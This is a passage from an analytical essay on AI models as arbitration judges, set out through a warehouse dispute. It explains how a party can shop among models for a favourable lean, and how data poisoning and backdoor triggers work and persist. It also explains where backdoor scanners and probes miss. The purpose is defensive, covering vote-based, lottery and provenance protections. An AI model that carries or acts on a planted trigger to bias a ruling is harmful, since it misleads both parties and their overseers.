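A company with many disputes can also choose which ones to take to a ruling. A warehouse chain could run 50 disputes through the model, settle the ones it would lose and seek rulings on the rest. A customer with only one dispute can't do this. Customers can also test their wording and evidence on the model, which cancels some of the chain's advantage, but whichever side submits last can test its argument against what the other side actually wrote.

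None of this requires access to the weights or any knowledge before the cutoff. If anything, an older model is a better target, because people have had longer to learn how it behaves.

### Choosing among old models

The side that picks the model has a further advantage. Suppose the contract allows any model with a cutoff before February 2026, and Bexley may choose one after the power cut. Ten models qualify. Each has a 10% chance of leaning Bexley's way on this sort of clause, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

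1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Bexley can find out which one by running the case through all ten models. With five models the chance would be 41%, and with 20 it would be 88%. Choosing among prompts as well adds more options.

Real models are not independent, because they share so much training data. If all ten always leaned the same way, the chance would stay at 10%, so the true figure is probably between 10% and 65%. A shared bias isn't reassuring, though, because choosing a different model wouldn't avoid it.

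The early cutoff doesn't prevent this. All ten models finished training before the dispute, so Bexley could truthfully tell Alder that nobody had doctored any of them for this case. Knowledge of the dispute affects the choice of model rather than the training data. Requiring both sides to agree on the model helps only if Alder runs its own tests or insists on choosing at random.

### When traders can price in a lean

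In his a16z crypto essay on AI judges, Andrew Hall responds to worries about bias by arguing that the model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable," because traders can allow for a bias they know about.

Take a share that pays $1 if a ceasefire holds. Traders expect a clear yes with 60% probability, a clear no with 20%, and an ambiguous outcome with 20%. If the judge splits ambiguous cases evenly, the share is worth 70 cents. If everyone knows that the model rules yes in 90% of ambiguous cases, it is worth

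0.60 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 78 cents.

Buyers pay 78 cents for a contract worth 78 cents, so the bias doesn't make the trade unfair, but it does make the price a worse forecast of the ceasefire. Hall makes the same complaint about existing markets, where prices mix the odds of an event with traders' guesses about how the judge will rule.

The reply fails when only some traders know about the bias. A trader who has discovered it can buy at 70 cents and expect to make 8 cents a share from those who haven't. Conditional misalignment and backdoors are hard to price because a trader who tests the model without the right cue will conclude that it is neutral.

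It also fails when interested parties can still change what the model reads. If a trader can get a favourable article into the judge's sources after the betting starts, the judge's lean depends on who has tested more articles, so others can't allow for it as they could for a fixed 90%.

Alder and Bexley have no share price to adjust. They could have adjusted the storage fee to account for a known bias, but they signed their contract in February and didn't pick the model until October.

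## What protection can be added to an early cutoff?

An early cutoff does not protect against an attacker who began before it. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, proved that taking a vote among models trained on data from different periods protects against some of these attackers. The guarantee holds however much poison the attacker writes, as long as he didn't start too early.

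### A vote among models from different months

The guarantee depends on dates that an attacker can't forge. Wang and Feizi give every training item a birth date, the time when it became available to collect. They assume an attacker can choose when to post something but can't backdate it. For web text, the date a crawler first saved it could serve as its birth date.

They then measure an attack by its timing instead of its size. If data collection ends in month *T*, and the attacker's first and last poisoned items date from months *a* and *b*, then

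earliness = *T* − *a* + 1

duration = *b* − *a* + 1.

An attack that runs from May to October, on data collected until December, has an earliness of eight months and a duration of six. Genuine items that the attacker keeps out of the data also count as poisoned.

The defence is called temporal aggregation. Each month the developer trains a new model on only the most recent data, keeps the older models, and lets the latest *k* of them vote. Suppose that the attack's earliness is at most *τ* months. Leave out the newest *τ* models, and let *A* be the number of the remaining ones that vote for the winner and *B* the number that vote for a rival. The theorem is that no such attack could have changed the winner if, for every rival,

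*A* ≥ *B* + min(*τ*, *k*) + *e*,

where *e* is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it wouldn't.

This holds because the attack can reach only the newest *τ* models. All of the poison dates from the last *τ* months, and no model trains on data from after its own month. The attack can't change the older models' votes, so the winner gets at least *A* votes, and the rival gets at most *B* plus the votes of all the newest models. If *A* is at least that large, allowing for the tie rule, the rival can't win.

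Suppose 24 monthly models judge a dispute between Alder and Bexley, and the attacker began at most 8 months before collection ended. Only the newest 8 models can be poisoned. If the other 16 vote 13 to 3 for Alder, Bexley can reach at most 3 + 8 = 11 votes, so Alder wins even if the attacker controls all 8. If they vote 11 to 5, Bexley could reach 13, and the theorem no longer guarantees the result, though this doesn't mean anyone tampered with it. If they vote 12 to 4, Bexley could reach a 12 to 12 tie, so the guarantee depends on the tie rule.

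The number of models limits how far back the guarantee reaches. Even a unanimous vote of 24 models covers only attacks that began at most 12 months before collection ended, because for earlier attacks the older models are a minority. If the warehouse association began posting in March 2023, its campaign would have an earliness of 23 months for data that closed in January 2025. Ruling out its influence would take at least 46 monthly models, with all the older ones in agreement.

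Wang and Feizi prove a similar result for attacks of limited duration at any time. The winner's lead must be large enough to survive the loss of any run of consecutive models that the attack could have reached. The guarantee is less useful for web text because old pages reappear in new crawls, so poison can keep entering the data long after the attacker stops. A campaign that has run for a decade, like Russia's about Crimea, would have reached every model.

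The timing argument is the limiting case of the earliness theorem. If data collection closed before the decision, an attacker who reacts to the decision can insert nothing, so *τ* is zero and a single model is enough. Voting becomes useful when the cutoff falls shortly after the decision. Suppose Alder and Bexley had used 24 monthly models with data up to June 2026, four months after they signed their contract. An attacker who began in February would have an earliness of five months, and a 13-to-6 vote among the 19 older models would still protect the ruling. But the theorem doesn't cover anyone who began before February, and nobody can tell from the votes when an attacker began.

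### From news headlines to language models

Wang and Feizi tested the method by sorting 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 news categories. For each month's headlines, they trained only on earlier months. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time, and adding older months lowered this slightly because the news changes. Voting by 24 monthly models provably protected a sizable share of the answers against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months before collection ended. For attacks of limited duration, the equivalent range was 6 to 9 months.

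These figures don't apply to large language models. Every monthly classifier used RoBERTa, an existing language model, to turn each headline into 768 numbers, and only a small final layer differed from month to month. Poison in RoBERTa's own training data could have swayed every vote at once, and the theorem doesn't cover it. RoBERTa also came out in 2019, after the last headline, so its data may be newer than any headline the classifiers had to sort. To get the full guarantee for language models, a developer would have to pretrain each voting model separately, and few could afford to do that every month.

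This protection might be built more cheaply from existing models. The proof for earliness still holds if each model also trains on all the older text, as language models usually do, because poison can't reach a model whose data closed before the poison appeared. If one developer had released five successive models with cutoffs six months apart, an attack that began less than 12 months before the newest cutoff could reach only the newest two, so a ruling on which the other three agree would stand. Wang and Feizi did not test this extrapolation from the proof, and it works only if the stated cutoffs are accurate.

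### Models from several developers

A vote among several developers' models protects against an attacker who has reached only one of them. Suppose that each of three models has a 5% chance of containing poison that favours Bexley. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least two of the three contain it is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

If all three developers collected the same poisoned page and their models learned the same thing from it, the probability is still 5%. It is therefore fair to assume independence if the attacker has a corrupt contractor at one developer, but not if the attacker posts on the open web.

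One poisoned model can still affect the outcome of a close case. If the two clean models each independently rule for Bexley half the time, Bexley wins 75% of the time. Bexley would win 50% of the time if all three models were clean, and 100% if the poisoned model were the only judge.

It is hard to measure how much poison models share, but researchers have measured how many mistakes they share. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a simple formula for how many independent votes *N* correlated voters are worth:

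*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Eight votes with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6.

The correlation can be much higher than that. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between different small models making rough numerical estimates, which makes 30 of them worth about 1.65 independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about 2.2 independent votes and was not meaningfully better than its best single member.

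Models may also share mistakes in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but correct models were often outvoted.

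The evidence on whether mixing developers helps is inconsistent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly between models from the same developer, which favours mixing. It also found a stronger correlation between more accurate models, so the best judges may make the most similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference between models of the same family and other models.

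Models that all answer a misleading question wrongly may still contain different backdoors, because their developers filter training data differently. A vote among models may therefore work better against a backdoor than these figures suggest. It would work badly against a false rule of contract law that had spread across the web, because the models would share that error like any other common misconception.

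Alder and Bexley could also require all three models to agree, and send the case to a human arbitrator if they don't. One poisoned model then couldn't decide the case, but it could still force a hearing and delay the payment, which might benefit Bexley.

### Drawing the judge by lot

Instead of holding a vote, the companies could list ten models in their contract and pick one at random after a dispute arises. An attacker who had poisoned one of the ten would have only a 10% chance of getting the judge he wanted. Bexley also couldn't try all ten and choose the one that favored it.

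The companies should agree on the list and the prompt when they sign, and draw the judge only after both sides have submitted their arguments. If Bexley knew the judge before submitting, it could test different versions of its argument on that model instead of having to write for all ten.

Whether picking one model by lot is safer than having the models vote depends on how many of them the attacker has poisoned. The table assumes that the case is clear enough for every clean model to rule against the attacker, and that the poison always works.

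| Poisoned models out of ten | Attacker's chance with a lot | Attacker's chance with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Taking a vote among the models works better against someone who has poisoned a few of them, such as a corrupt contractor. Choosing one model at random works better if the attacker has poisoned most of them but not all. Neither helps if every developer collected the same poison. Choosing at random also reduces accuracy, because a list of ten models will usually include some that are worse at law than the best one.

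Both sides need to be able to check the draw. They could agree in the contract to use the first draw of a named public lottery after the arguments have been submitted, with a fixed rule for turning its numbers into a choice of model. If Bexley's own computer produced the random number, Alder couldn't tell whether Bexley had rerun the program until it got a number it liked.

### Records of where the data came from

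For decades, people had this kind of suspicion about a set of US cryptography standards. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the "seed" numbers behind the elliptic curves in a standard adopted in 2000, but did not explain where the numbers came from. Some people feared that the agency had tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. Everyone could see that the seeds were old, but that did not address this fear.

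In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result by writing his own version of the program. He calculates that even if the NSA had been free to pick any moment in 1997 or 1998, it would have had barely 30 bits of freedom, about a billion options. Outsiders had described a method of planting a weakness, but it relied on 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options. Most specialists already trusted the curves, but ruling out that method required knowing where the seeds came from.

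The date of a model's weights shows when outsiders could no longer add text to its training data, but not what they had already added. A developer could narrow the possibilities by publishing records that other people can check, listing each dataset's source, download date and hash, and the filters used on it.

A few developers go further and publish the data itself. *Gaperon* (2025) describes three French-English models, with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose creators released the training data, code and weights. Someone who doubted such a model could search its data for articles about power cuts and warehouses, and see which websites they came from.

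But checking trillions of tokens is much harder than checking a handful of seeds. You can't tell a writer's motive from a page's source, and some poison looks unrelated to its effect. Public data is most useful once somebody has a specific suspicion. If Alder hears in 2027 that a warehouse association flooded trade forums with false articles in 2023, it can look for those articles in the data. If it finds them, it can ask a different model for a new ruling.

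### Filters and harmless test backdoors

A developer can filter out poison only if something distinguishes it from ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues think filters for garbled text might catch their gibberish attack, and filters for toxic text might catch some of their jailbreak examples. They expect most filters to miss their false claims and product comparisons, which are in normal English. Checking documents by hand is practically impossible at this scale.

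Results from fine-tuning are no more encouraging. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning poisoned data, including having another model paraphrase every example, and their attack still worked after each one. They recommend examining the finished model as well as the data.

A quality filter can even help a poisoner. *Gaperon* mixed 35 exam-style questions from standard AI tests into about 100,000 web documents and ranked them all with four filters. One widely used filter put every question from two of the three tests in its top 5%. Keeping only that top 5% would make those questions about 20 times as common in the training data. The experiment didn't include any poison, but false rules of contract law written as tidy questions with worked answers might get the same boost. *Gaperon*'s own filter, which judged documents on qualities such as accuracy and clarity, didn't noticeably favour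 the exam questions.

Developers can find out how vulnerable their models are by poisoning their own training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest planting harmless backdoors in a large training run, using different amounts of poisoned data, and checking at the end which still work. The *Gaperon* team planted two backdoors, which switch English text to French or German. Each had 25,600 poisoned samples, and the models saw each sample only once among trillions of tokens. The triggers worked about 90% of the time in the smallest model and at least 98% of the time in the two larger ones.

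That is about a hundred times the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used, so it doesn't show whether 250 would be enough at this scale. It does show that a backdoor can persist despite trillions of tokens of clean text. The team tested the triggers on web documents rather than in conversations, so it's unclear how well they would survive post-training.

If a harmless backdoor planted by the developer survives the whole process, a malicious one with a similar design and amount of text probably would too. If it doesn't survive, that is weaker evidence of safety, because an attacker might choose a better trigger or write more text. Planting the samples on real websites, rather than directly in the dataset, would also test the crawler and the filters. The developer has to keep the trigger secret or leave the backdoor out of the version it sells, since a party losing a case could otherwise use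 it to spoil the ruling.

### Searching a model for a hidden trigger

Buyers can also look for a backdoor in the finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or what it does. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. When the scanner feeds a model the special markers that normally open a turn in a conversation, the model may output fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then checks whether any fragment draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. It doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

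According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that always gives the same response. It also found a working trigger in most of the six models that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). The models had at most 14 billion parameters.

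A clean scan is worth something, but how much depends on the type of backdoor. Suppose that a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor. If the scanner misses 12% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean scan lowers the chance to

(0.10 × 0.12) / (0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90) ≈ 1.3%.

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the backdoor's response is always the same. A backdoor that made a judge favour one side would produce different wording in every case. If the scanner missed half of such backdoors, a clean scan would lower the chance of one only to about 5%. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) notes that the scanner can't repair a model, so if it finds a backdoor, the buyer's main option is to discard the model.

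A larger test gave less reassuring results. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 words and pieces of words on each model and ranked them by how often each produced that behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. More sophisticated searches, which used the model's internal calculations to build a trigger step by step, never found it.

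Even 14 out of 28 overstates what a buyer could expect, because the team had put the real trigger on the list of candidates, and a buyer couldn't be sure his own list would include it. False leads were also common. In one model, 97% of the random candidates produced the bad behaviour, so the real trigger couldn't stand out.

A guess at the trigger can set off a backdoor without being exact, but it may have to be very close. One of Hughes and colleagues' models had a trigger based on one US president's name, and it also responded strongly to the names of two others. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tied a backdoor to a citation of one internet standard. It worked 96% of the time with citations from the same series of standards, but only 17% of the time with similar-looking citations from other organisations.

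Lelle's work concerns adapters, so it is relevant to a company that hires a consultant to fine-tune its judge. Testing adapters with a fixed set of phrases identified every poisoned one when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, the test still found 83% to 87% of them, with no false alarms. Examining only the weights worked perfectly for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but scored 0.65 for one with 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

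A scanner's verdict can also be too vague to use. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so a buyer who got a "suspicious" verdict would have learned very little.

The backdoors in these tests came from fine-tuning or from direct changes to the weights, so the error rates may not apply to poison that a stranger added to pretraining data. A model that saw each poisoned page once among trillions of tokens may be less likely to recite it. Researchers can practise on the harmless backdoors in the *Gaperon* models, which are more realistic. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced the French backdoor through the 8-billion-parameter model. In the middle layers, its signal was separate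 from the patterns the model normally uses to represent a language, so a defence that looked for signs of French there would miss it.

It may be easier to detect a backdoor as it activates than to find its trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments with probes, simple classifiers that monitor a model's internal numbers while it works. The probes scored above 0.99 on the same scale at detecting when a backdoored test model was about to misbehave, even without being given the trigger. If Alder and Bexley can run the model themselves, they could use a probe during the ruling. They couldn't do this with a hosted model, and Microsoft's scanner needs the weights as well.

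The hardest backdoor in Hughes and colleagues' collection made a model negative about one famous person whenever he came up, with no special phrase needed. It worked in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The team notes that a search through possible triggers won't find this backdoor unless the defender already suspects the name.

Alder and Bexley know which names to suspect because theirs are the only two in the case. They can replace their names with "the customer" and "the warehouse" in every document before the model reads it. This takes almost no effort and disables any backdoor that depends on either company's name. It wouldn't disable a backdoor that depends on the standard wording of the clause about events beyond a company's control, since the model has to read that clause to decide the case.
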